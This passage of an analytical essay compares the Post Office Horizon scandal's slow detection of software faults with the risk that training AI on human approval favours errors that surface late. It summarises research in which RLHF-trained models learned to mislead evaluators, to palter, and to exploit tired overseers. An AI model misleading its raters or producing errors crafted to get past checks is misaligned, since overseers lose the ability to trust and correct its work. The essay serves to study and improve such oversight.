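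Subpostmasters made that count at least every five weeks, so the first sign of a false shortfall usually came quickly. But the count showed only that the till did not match the software's records. A subpostmaster who had lost money, stolen it or typed in a wrong figure saw the same result as one whose software had recorded a delivery that never happened. Somebody had to work out which it was, and the Post Office generally assumed that the till was wrong.

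### Callendar Square, 2000 to 2010

The first of three well-documented faults is named after a branch in Falkirk. In Legacy Horizon, each counter in a branch kept a copy of the branch's records and passed new entries to the others. Sometimes a counter locked up and stopped receiving them. Staff who moved cash between tills could then see no sign of the transfer and enter it again, which made the accounts wrong.

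The Callendar Square branch reported the problem in September 2005. In February 2006 a Fujitsu support engineer wrote in the company's records that it had existed for years and affected several branches most weeks. She doubted a supplier's claim to have finally fixed the fault, and kept the ticket open to check. She was right to do so, but her note also suggests that Fujitsu had come to accept a recurring fault, much as NASA's managers came to accept problems in what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

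The parties to the 2019 case agreed that the fault occurred from 2000 to 2006 but disputed when it stopped. Fraser concluded that its effects lasted until 2010. Fujitsu had known about the fault for at least the last four of those ten years, though it believed that a software update in 2006 had cured it. The detection latency is unknown because nobody has established when an engineer first connected the locked counters with wrong accounts.

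The cause could have been recognised earlier. If the fault affected several branches most weeks, several subpostmasters could have reported a duplicated transfer most weeks. Each report could have led somebody to ask which other branches had the same problem and whether the Post Office was demanding money from them. Instead, engineers handled the fault as a series of separate incidents.

### Dalmellington, 2010 to 2015

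Dalmellington, in Ayrshire, had an outreach service, which brings post office services to places without a full branch. In October 2015 the subpostmaster there scanned a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

Fujitsu then searched its records for the same pattern and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches since 2010. Sixty-five happened in 2010, the first year of Horizon Online, and between 6 and 16 happened each year after that. Post Office or branch staff had corrected 108 at the time, and the remaining four needed more investigation.

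The detection latency in this case depends on what counts as the error. People noticed most of the wrong amounts fairly soon, probably because the Post Office could compare the cash it had sent with the cash a branch had recorded. The underlying fault went unrecognised for about five years (between 4.75 and 5.75, because the month it began is uncertain).

The corrections themselves may have delayed recognition of the fault. Clerks could send a branch an entry that corrected its books, and after that nobody had to explain why the same delivery had appeared twice. Each of the 65 cases in 2010 was a chance to ask why. A company that measured how quickly it corrected each wrong balance would have seen good results that year.

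### The suspense account, 2010 to 2013

A suspense account holds a discrepancy until somebody deals with it. Because of a fault, Horizon Online failed to delete some temporary records for these accounts and later reused them. The fault affected 14 branches.

Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm that the Post Office hired in 2012 after pressure from MPs, described the consequences in its interim report of July 2013. One branch had a temporary shortfall of about £9,800, another had a surplus of about £3,200, and the discrepancies at the other twelve were all below £200.

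| Date | What happened | What could have led to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Horizon Online kept records that it should have deleted | A test that simulated a whole year of accounts |
| 2011 | The first discrepancies appeared, and the Post Office asked some branches to make good incorrect amounts | A search for other branches with discrepancies of the same kind |
| Around January 2012 | Branches reported discrepancies. The Post Office found no cause and wrote off the largest shortfall | Treating the unexplained result as an open question for Fujitsu's engineers |
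| January 2013 | The problem came back, and Fujitsu identified Horizon as the cause | – |

Fraser dated the effects from 2010, while Second Sight put the first occurrence in 2011. Both could be right if the faulty records existed before anyone's accounts were visibly wrong. If onset means the start of the fault in 2010, detection latency was between two and three years. The fault was recognised about 12 months after the reports of January 2012.

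The Post Office behaved better here than in most cases, since it did not make the subpostmaster pay a large sum that nobody could explain. But writing off the money ended the search, and the cause became clear only because the fault recurred a year later and branches complained again. The fault affected only 14 of more than 11,000 branches, and a subpostmaster with a discrepancy of £50 had little reason to report it. In the two-rate model, the small losses kept the harm rate low, and there seems to have been little or no checking to make up for it.

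### The judge's list of 29 items

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 items, of which 15 arose in Legacy Horizon, 12 in Horizon Online and two in both. It gives dates for nearly every item, but it was not compiled to measure how long errors went undetected.

Most of the dates are years in which a fault had effects, but some are dates on which somebody mentioned the fault or updated its entry in the Known Error Log, a Fujitsu database for support staff. For example, the entry on problems with replacing counter equipment dates from 2000, and staff last updated it in 2007. At least one person had noticed something by 2000, so the next seven years can't be detection latency.

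The end dates can also mislead. The effects of three Legacy Horizon faults end in 2010, the year the Post Office retired that system. They may have stopped because the software was no longer in use, whether or not anybody had understood the faults. Not every item harmed subpostmasters, since Fraser stated that five of the 29 had no effect on branch accounts.

Fraser wrote the list in 2019, so it could not include a fault from 2017 that took ten years to surface. A plot of the list by starting date might therefore misleadingly suggest that Post Office staff had become much quicker to find errors, because the faults from 2000 seem to last up to ten years and the two from 2017 a year or less. Faults can take even longer to surface. An independent investigation concluded only in 2024 that Capture, a program some branches used in the 1990s, had probably created false shortfalls too. The government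 has now ordered an inquiry into other software from before Horizon.

### Why evaluation failed

Horizon's complexity is a weak explanation for what went wrong. The system handled about 6 million transactions a day, but most of its work was addition. Worden thought it was probably no more complex than the systems of the large banks he had worked for, some parts of which "nobody dares touch". Fraser agreed that Horizon's age and untidy growth did not by themselves show how well it performed. The larger failures were in how people treated disagreement with it.

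The presumption that Horizon was right began with the helpline, where staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Similar reports had come from all over the country, but subpostmasters couldn't know that, and perhaps the people who answered their calls couldn't either.

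Someone on the helpline could have dismissed these reports in good faith. Suppose that 1,000 branches a month report a shortfall and that the software caused ten of them. A helpline worker who always blames the branch is right 99% of the time. After a year, though, the helpline has turned away 120 correct reports of software faults. That would be plenty to identify a common cause if anybody compared them, but workers who judge each call separately would never find it.

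From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's detailed records to produce such evidence. Even the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, and the parties disputed before Fraser whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking.

The contract made matters worse by placing the loss on whoever reported it. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang for help 91 times in 2004 about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won, and the legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. After cases like his, a subpostmaster with a shortfall would reasonably pay it and say nothing.

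Payment also damaged the evidence. When a subpostmaster put her own money in the till, the cash agreed with Horizon and the next count showed nothing wrong. Falsely declaring that the cash was there also hid the shortfall. From 2005 the Post Office made both more likely by no longer letting subpostmasters leave a disputed shortfall in a suspense account. They had to pay it or accept it as a debt before they could start the next trading period, and could dispute it only by telephone. Once paid, a false shortfall looked like a recovered loss in the Post Office's figures.

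The Post Office's incentives were no better. In the payroll case, an engineer's mistake cost the night workers money and saved the care-home company the same amount. The Post Office was in a similar position to the company. When Horizon showed a false shortfall and a subpostmaster paid it, the Post Office, which had the power to investigate, gained money it wasn't owed. This doesn't necessarily mean that anybody wanted the errors, but an organisation that loses nothing from a mistake has less reason to look for it.

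### Faults that some people knew about

Presumptions and incentives can explain why people failed to recognise a fault, but Fujitsu's own monitoring picked up the receipts and payments mismatch, another fault on Fraser's list, in September 2010. The mismatch occurred mostly between August and October that year. It could make a discrepancy disappear from a branch's screen while leaving it in the Post Office's central records, and Second Sight later reported that it had affected 62 branches. Fujitsu found it within weeks or a few months, which is a success by the standard of detection latency.

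Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a remedy. According to the notes of the meeting, they worried that if the fault became widely known, branches would lose confidence in Horizon and legal cases might be affected. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft after she had argued that Horizon was unreliable. Nobody told her lawyers about the new fault. It can't have caused her losses, which dated from before Horizon Online, but it would have shown the jury that the software could be wrong.

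People at different levels recognised that Horizon could produce false shortfalls at very different times.

| Who | When |
|---|---|
| Alan Bates, who told the Post Office that he suspected Horizon | Late 2000 |
| An independent expert, Jason Coyne, in a legal dispute over the Cleveleys branch in Lancashire | 2004 |
| Fujitsu support staff, in the note about Callendar Square | February 2006 at the latest |
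| Post Office staff who dealt with the mismatch fault | Autumn 2010 at the latest |
| A barrister advising the Post Office, who warned that a Fujitsu expert had not told courts about known faults | July 2013 |
| The High Court | December 2019 |

The Post Office settled the Cleveleys dispute, and Coyne's opinion had little effect at the time, though he later became the subpostmasters' expert in the case that Fraser decided. Second Sight's interim report disclosed faults that the public had not known about, but it also said that the firm had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, which the Post Office could quote in Horizon's defence. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015.

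Post Office managers count as people responsible, but Bates doesn't, and neither does a support engineer who can fix software but can't stop a prosecution. On the dates known so far, roughly eleven years passed from the start of the roll-out until some Post Office staff certainly knew that Horizon could misstate a branch's accounts. The nine years from then until the judgment were mostly a different kind of failure, because the Post Office had the information and kept telling courts, MPs and subpostmasters that the system was robust.

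One could object that an organisation hasn't recognised an error until its decision-makers have. Senior managers may have believed the assurances they received, in which case their detection latency was longer than eleven years, partly because people below them denied the errors. Williams's remaining volumes should help show whether this happened, because they will cover who knew what.

### How much the case supports the latency argument

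Four faults have enough dates for a comparison.

| Fault | Onset | Recognition of the cause | Detection latency | What led to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | September 2010 | Weeks or months | Fujitsu's monitoring |
| Suspense account | 2010 | January 2013 | Two to three years | Reports from branches |
| Dalmellington | 2010 | October 2015 | About five years | A report from a branch |
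| Callendar Square | 2000 | Not documented | Unknown | Unknown |

The suspense account and Dalmellington faults fit part of the argument well. They lasted for years while the Post Office traded normally, and engineers found the causes after the faults had put subpostmasters' money at risk. The Post Office's ordinary figures did not reveal the faults, and some of them, such as the money it recovered from subpostmasters, could look better because of the errors.

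The case does not show latency rising over time. All three faults with a known latency began in 2010, the year the Post Office introduced Horizon Online, so they can't show whether later faults took longer to find. Latency may have been just as long in 2000, in which case the Post Office never had good control of its software, rather than gradually losing it. The move from paper to Horizon probably made errors harder for subpostmasters to trace, since they could no longer follow every figure themselves, but nobody has comparable records of how long errors lasted in the paper accounts.

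Denial is just as serious a problem for anyone who wants to use latency as a warning. In the mismatch case, a monitor of detection latency would have shown a healthy organisation, even though people with the right information didn't pass it on to a court. Slow recognition was a large part of the scandal, but faster recognition without disclosure would not have kept Misra out of prison.

Horizon's errors were also easier to find in one way than an AI system's might be. Conventional software makes the same mistake when the same conditions return. That is how the suspense account fault came to light after a year, and why Fujitsu could search for every duplicated delivery once it knew the pattern. An AI system that writes an insurer's letters may get a detail wrong for one customer and right for the next, with no fixed pattern to search for. On the other hand, few organisations could charge their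 errors to the people who reported them as easily as the Post Office did.

Fujitsu's support tickets could still show whether detection latency rose. Thousands of them came out in the litigation, with dates for when a branch or a monitor first reported a problem and when an engineer identified the cause. Researchers could take a random sample from each year, estimate when each fault began and record who found it. They would also have to allow for faults that no ticket mentions, including those that caused shortfalls which subpostmasters paid without telling anybody.

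## Why might training AI on human approval favour errors that surface late?

When people approve an AI system's answer without noticing an error in it, training on that approval can make similar errors more likely. Horizon's faults, by contrast, were programming accidents. When a subpostmaster paid a false shortfall, the payment hid the fault but didn't cause Horizon to develop more like it.

Developers usually collect approval at a fixed moment. A paid rater compares two answers within minutes, a user clicks thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, and an editor accepts a letter before it goes out. Training penalises the errors people have noticed by then, but an error that surfaces later carries no penalty unless somebody changes the rating.

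Suppose the insurer trains its letter-writing AI on its editors' decisions. Editors reject letters that get a customer's name wrong, but an editor who hasn't opened the customer's file would see nothing wrong with a false promise of flood cover. With enough training, the AI would almost never get names wrong but might promise the wrong cover as often as before.

The problem comes from the timing of the score, so it isn't limited to human raters. An automated test that runs once, when a program is finished, also lets through whatever it can't detect. Developers now use other training signals as well, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

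### Removal and conversion

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors in a batch of work. Half become visible after one week and half after a year, so their mean latency is 26.5 weeks. The developers then train the system for three rounds on the approval people give at the end of the first week. Each round removes 80% of the remaining early errors, which fall from 500 to 100, then 20, then 4.

If training clears errors by teaching the system to get those points right, only 504 errors remain, nearly all of them late. Mean latency then rises to 51.6 weeks, even though there are no more late errors than before. But training may also convert some early errors into late ones, when the system still gets a point wrong but in a way that nobody notices in the first week. If half of the cleared errors are converted, the three rounds add 200, 40 and 8 late errors, raising their number from 500 to 748.

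| | Before training | After removal | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early errors per batch | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| Late errors per batch | 500 | 500 | 748 |
| Mean latency | 26.5 weeks | 51.6 weeks | 51.7 weeks |
| Error stock, at one batch a week | 26,500 | 26,004 | 38,900 |

Latency nearly doubles after either removal or conversion, and the number of errors that people find in the first week falls by 99%, so neither measure distinguishes the two. The error stock does, because it hardly changes after removal but grows by almost half after conversion.

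Only conversion weakens human evaluation. After removal, people are as good as ever at spotting any particular kind of mistake, and there are fewer to spot. After conversion, 248 errors that they would have caught within a week go unnoticed for a year. The total number of errors still falls from 1,000 to 752, so the developers could truthfully report that the system had improved.

To find out which had happened, they would have to examine samples of work from before and after training equally thoroughly, with no time limit. A 10% sample would contain about 50 late errors after removal and about 75 after conversion.

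### When conversion is likely

Training favours whatever raters approve most often, which is frequently the correct answer. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of answers that are wrong but plausible, 25% of admissions that the system doesn't know, and 10% of plainly wrong answers. If the system can find the correct answer, training pushes it towards that answer and removes errors. If it can't, because the task is too hard or it lacks the information, the plausible wrong answer is the best-rated option left.

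Conversion should therefore be most common at the limit of what a system can do. Better systems answer more questions correctly, but people also give them harder work, which is harder for raters to judge.

Training might also do more than remove the errors raters catch. If the insurer's AI learns to consult the customer's file to get names right, it may also get the flood cover right. Late errors would then fall along with early ones, even though no rater penalised the late ones. Experiments so far have only partly shown how often this happens.

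### The 2024 experiment on misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes errors harder to see. They used two small models of the time. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

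The question-answering model was trained on two scores, one that imitated human judgments on this task and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. A pilot study had found that people evaluating programs mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the training score for programs was whether they passed the two simplest tests available.

People then judged the models' work from before and after training without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They hired ten students who knew the programming language to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

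| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more accurate after training. In the task-specific condition, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they hadn't become lazier. The wrong answers were better argued and the wrong programs were harder to check. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed score caused the problem.

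These results look like conversion, but the study did not measure latency. It showed that more errors got past a check of three or ten minutes, but not when they would have surfaced. Many of the faulty programs would have failed a fuller set of tests immediately. Wen and colleagues also studied only two kinds of task and did not compare evaluators of different ability.

### What the training setup left out

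Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later set out to build on the experiment and instead found more serious flaws in its code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the passage at all, so it had no way to tell whether an answer was right.

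The critics reran one of the two question-answering conditions with a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both the system and the scorer full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training score rose. When they put the shortened passages back and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the original pattern was fragile even with information missing.

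Their rerun also has gaps, since they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators and examined the programming task only briefly. The software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but in the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect on that task. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the rest of the study.

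The forum version also includes a reply from Wen's side that shortened inputs are common in training software, that many companies can't afford anything better, and that real raters don't have time to read long documents either. This reply has some force, since the insurer's editor who approves letters without opening the files provides much the same kind of score as a model that never saw the passage. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and a careful developer would not train a system on questions it can't answer. The study is best read as evidence that approval training can convert errors when neither the system nor the rater has the facts. It provides little evidence about how often that happens at a well-run laboratory.

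Other evidence also suggests that training on human approval could favour errors that surface late, though it doesn't measure latency either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made AI assistants more prone to misleading statements, particularly paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A rater who checks each statement for accuracy would find nothing wrong with a paltering answer.

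Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate data on user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted. The study doesn't show that the users with regrets had given the good ratings, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may simply want to defer to Claude.

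### Ratings after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of feedback using a simulated shop where a chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution has to ask the chatbot which ones have it. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, a false assurance earns a good rating. When the researchers trained a chatbot on these early ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while customers' real benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing.

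Liang and colleagues propose showing the rater a simulated outcome before they score a conversation, which gives them some of the benefit of waiting for the real one. Another AI model simulates what the customer decides and what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to be 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot's wording can't influence it, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes.

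They then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
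| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that surveyed customers right after their conversations would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. It would have learned of the problem only after customers had been harmed, when they returned their televisions.

The experiment was much simpler than most work. The simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, and the customer finds out as soon as she uses it. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture complicated chains of events. The training ratings also came from an AI model standing in for customers, although real people took part in the final test.

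An inaccurate simulator does no harm if its errors are unrelated to the chatbot's. But if the simulator and the insurer's chatbot both misread the same flood clause, the simulated customer's claim would succeed, and the rater would approve an incorrect letter. The method removes the incentive to oversell, but it can't penalise an error whose consequences the simulator doesn't predict.

### Tired overseers and training

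Raters could also get worse at catching errors as the systems improve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. A person who oversees an AI agent for hours gets tired and approves plans quickly, particularly plans that read well. The developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the agent on them. The agent then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easier to skim, so the next overseer has even less reason to look closely.

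Fatigue could also change which errors training penalises. Suppose an alert overseer notices 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, while a tired overseer notices 60% and 5%. The alert overseer is a little over twice as likely to penalise an obvious error as a subtle one, and the tired overseer is 12 times as likely. The tired overseer's approvals provide weaker training overall and favour subtle errors much more strongly. In the example of the 1,000 errors, increasing fatigue would make conversion more likely in each round than in the one before.

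The case for this loop rests on argument, and Mitchell and her co-authors don't claim to have measured it. There is some evidence for parts of it. He and colleagues, for example, found that human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment, though those reviewers may have had good reasons. Nobody has shown that training a system on such approvals made its errors subtler. To test the loop, a developer could train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested overseers and the other on approvals from the same people at the end of long shifts, then have experts examine both agents' work without a time limit.

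Mitchell and colleagues, like Pistillo and colleagues, suggest interrupting the loop by planting known errors in agents' work and giving overseers who miss them a break or further training. A company can also rotate people between tasks and re-examine past decisions. Planted errors are especially useful because they test overseers' alertness without relying on overseers' own opinions of it, and a developer could discard approvals given while overseers were missing them.

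These measures are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge employees. Another weakness is that planted errors test only how well overseers catch the kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of, while training may be producing unfamiliar ones.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a changing plan as it runs. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

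### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct remedy is to withhold the reward until the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that does this with forecasts. An AI agent estimates how likely a future event is, and the environment calculates the reward only after looking up what happened. This suits forecasts because each question comes with a date and a public answer, whereas an unnoticed error in an insurance letter has neither.

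In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) simulated a business in which an AI agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days and receives a single grade, based on profit, at the end. Some mistakes take weeks to show. For example, a restaurant gradually orders less after a delivery falls short. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model on daily scores for restocking single items, the daily scores rose but the 90-day profit fell. This is a clear example, though only in a simulation, of early scoring making later results worse.

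Leading models rarely dealt with the delayed effect by themselves. In 323 runs where customers could react to short deliveries, the agents wrote down the link between falling orders and their own shortfalls in 69 (21%). They both did this and protected all their customers within three days in only 12 runs (4%).

Bansal and colleagues then trained an openly available model on late rewards. They restored old runs to a morning between day 60 and day 85, had the model continue each one four times, and rewarded the continuations that ended with more profit than the original run. On a business the model had never seen, the share of 90-day runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. Average profit improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be chance. The trained model still lost money on average. It protected its customers more reliably, but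 did so by making expensive emergency purchases.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to learn from late rewards. A single grade at the end doesn't show which of many decisions was responsible. In half of the groups of four continuations, all four won or all four lost, so the model learned nothing from comparing them. Because training started no earlier than day 60, no continuation lasted more than 30 days, which is too short to cover the slowest consequences. Bansal and colleagues could at least return to the same morning as often as they liked, which is impossible in a real business.

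Real outcomes also take time to arrive. In the example of the 1,000 errors, developers who train on approval given after a week wait three weeks for three rounds. If they waited a year for the late errors to appear, three rounds would take three years, and by then they would probably have replaced the system.

Some outcomes never reach the developers. Suppose the insurer scores its AI by the complaints it receives within a year. Training would then penalise a false promise of flood cover if a flood led the customer to complain. But the customer who paid for her own roof because a letter wrongly denied her storm cover would never complain, so her letter would count as a success. If scoring after a week could favour late errors over early ones, scoring after a year could favour errors that are never traced.

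### Helping people to see late errors sooner

Developers can also try to make late errors visible at the time of approval. If an AI checker compared every letter with the customer's file, an editor could reject a false promise of flood cover immediately. Suppose such checks made 300 of the 500 late errors visible in the first week. After three rounds of training without conversion, about 206 errors would remain instead of 504. Their mean latency would still be about 50 weeks, so latency can stay high even when a remedy prevents most of the errors.

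The gain depends on the checker noticing what people miss. It may not always do so, partly because AI judges can share the same errors, as Hossain and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than guessing on their own models, whose misleading errors had emerged from ordinary training. A checker that performs well on errors made for a test may therefore do badly on errors that training produces.

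Thorough human examination avoids both problems, but Wen and colleagues describe expert ratings without a time limit as too costly for large-scale training. A developer could use them on a small random sample instead. If a thorough examination takes 20 times as long as an ordinary review, examining 5% of the work would double the cost of reviewing. Training would then penalise some errors that ordinary reviewers miss, and because the sample is random, any type of work could be examined. The sample would also provide the count of late errors needed to tell removal from conversion, except for errors that even careful experts can't recognise.

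## What do records of AI-assisted work show so far?

Software is the best place to look for evidence because developers keep a dated history of every change. To test the latency argument, a record would have to cover several years and show when each error entered the work, when someone responsible recognised it, and what led to the discovery. The 2026 studies contain some of these details, but none contains all of them.

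### Flagged issues in public code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 changes that AI coding assistants had made to 6,299 public software projects. They ran automated checking tools on each file immediately before and after a change, and attributed to the AI any new issue on a line the change had touched. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one issue, and together they introduced 484,366 issues. The researchers then looked for 464,900 of these issues in the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% were still there.

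| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Share still present |
|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

If developers removed issues at a constant rate, as in the two-rate model, far fewer of the old ones would be left. If the newest issues were six weeks old on average, a rate that left 21.3% of them would leave about one in 10,000 after nine months, but 22.8% of the oldest issues remained. Most issues therefore seem to disappear quickly, while the rest stay for a long time. But the groups come from different periods and tool versions, so the table can't show whether removal has become slower.

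A surviving issue doesn't show that a harmful error went undetected. Many developers run these checking tools themselves, so they may have known about an issue and decided to leave it. About 89% of the issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. When two of the researchers inspected 99 issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms. The study also counted an issue as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for another reason, so an issue could disappear without anyone having detected it. The tools could not have flagged the care-home company's payroll rule, which was valid code that paid the wrong rate.

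The hand inspection also raises doubt about the 22.7% figure. Liu and colleagues' accuracy scores imply that 48 of the 99 inspected issues were still present, about twice the share in the full data. The inspected issues seem to have come from at most about 100 changes, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the overall figure mostly reflects a few changes that added huge numbers of issues, which were soon removed.

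A few of the study's examples come closer to measuring detection latency. An AI agent called Devin introduced a reference to an undefined variable in firecrawl, a popular open-source tool, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Someone must have recognised the error by then, so 42 days is an upper limit on its latency. GitHub Copilot made a similar mistake in Intel's librealsense software, and the fix took about three weeks. A systematic collection of such cases would be much more useful than the survival rate, particularly if it included human errors. Liu and colleagues had no human comparison because developers often use AI without leaving any trace, so the survival rate can't show whether AI's issues last longer than people's.

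### Two readings of a flat revert rate

He and colleagues studied a firm that set out to double its output, following it for 28 months, from before most developers used AI until AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the number of developers also grew, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

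| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes (the revert rate) fell slightly. He et al. found some further evidence for the optimistic reading, that the code was no worse than before. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature.

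The revert rate could also stay flat under the pessimistic reading, in which errors piled up unnoticed. Suppose 4 in 100 changes used to be bad and developers reversed half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If 8 in 100 are now bad and developers reverse a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%, but six bad changes in every 100 remain instead of two.

Rapid growth can also lower the revert rate, because the rate compares reversals of older changes with a larger volume of new work. Volume at this firm grew by an average of about 9% a month. If developers typically reversed a bad change two months after merging it, the revert rate would look about 15% lower than at a firm with steady output. If most reversals happen within days, the effect is tiny.

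He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, which fits the pessimistic reading. The extra fixes might have repaired new AI errors, or they might equally have cleared a backlog of old human ones, and He and colleagues had no data to distinguish the two. They also warn that AI tools write titles in a more uniform format, which affects how studies like theirs classify changes.

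He and colleagues reasonably conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, but the latency argument doesn't predict one. The study doesn't record when people recognised errors or what led them to look.

Much larger studies of public code are also divided. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed changes by the AI agent Claude Code 32% less often than human changes. It also checked who had made the last change to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. For all three agents studied, the agent had made that change less often than its share of the project's changes would predict. This is probably the best evidence that AI doesn't introduce more bugs than people do, and it covers more than 60 million bug fixes. But the analysis includes only fixes by humans, and developers who use an agent to write code may well use it to repair the code too.

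*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code involving AI was not much less stable at first, but it needed slightly more fixes later and took significantly longer to settle down. The extra work was concentrated in a minority of cases. Later fixes are consistent with errors taking longer to surface, but developers also revise code because their plans change, and the time until code settles includes both kinds of change.

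### Who looks at AI's code

Other studies count reviews rather than the errors reviewers found. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had reviewed it within eight weeks. In 332 active repositories, the review rate was 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others. The gap was no longer consistent when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a small number of people who merge a lot of AI code could account for much of it.

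Projects also seem to choose which AI changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, as were 41% of their changes to the structure of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rate ranged from 8% to 14%. The paper presents this as a sensible response to risk, since a faulty test doesn't break the product. But developers use tests to find errors in the rest of the code, so a weak test that nobody reads could lengthen the detection latency of errors it was supposed to catch.

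The evidence on review speed is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, and suggests that some agents get simpler tasks. At the firm in He and colleagues' study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size. Reviewers there still spent time on the AI changes they examined.

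### Delays within an agent's run

Researchers have measured delay most precisely within single runs, in which an AI agent works through a task step by step and leaves a complete log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, includes an analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In runs from the larger of its two sources, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median delay before the failure became visible was a further 67% of the run. The median delay was only 5.5 steps because many of the runs were short.

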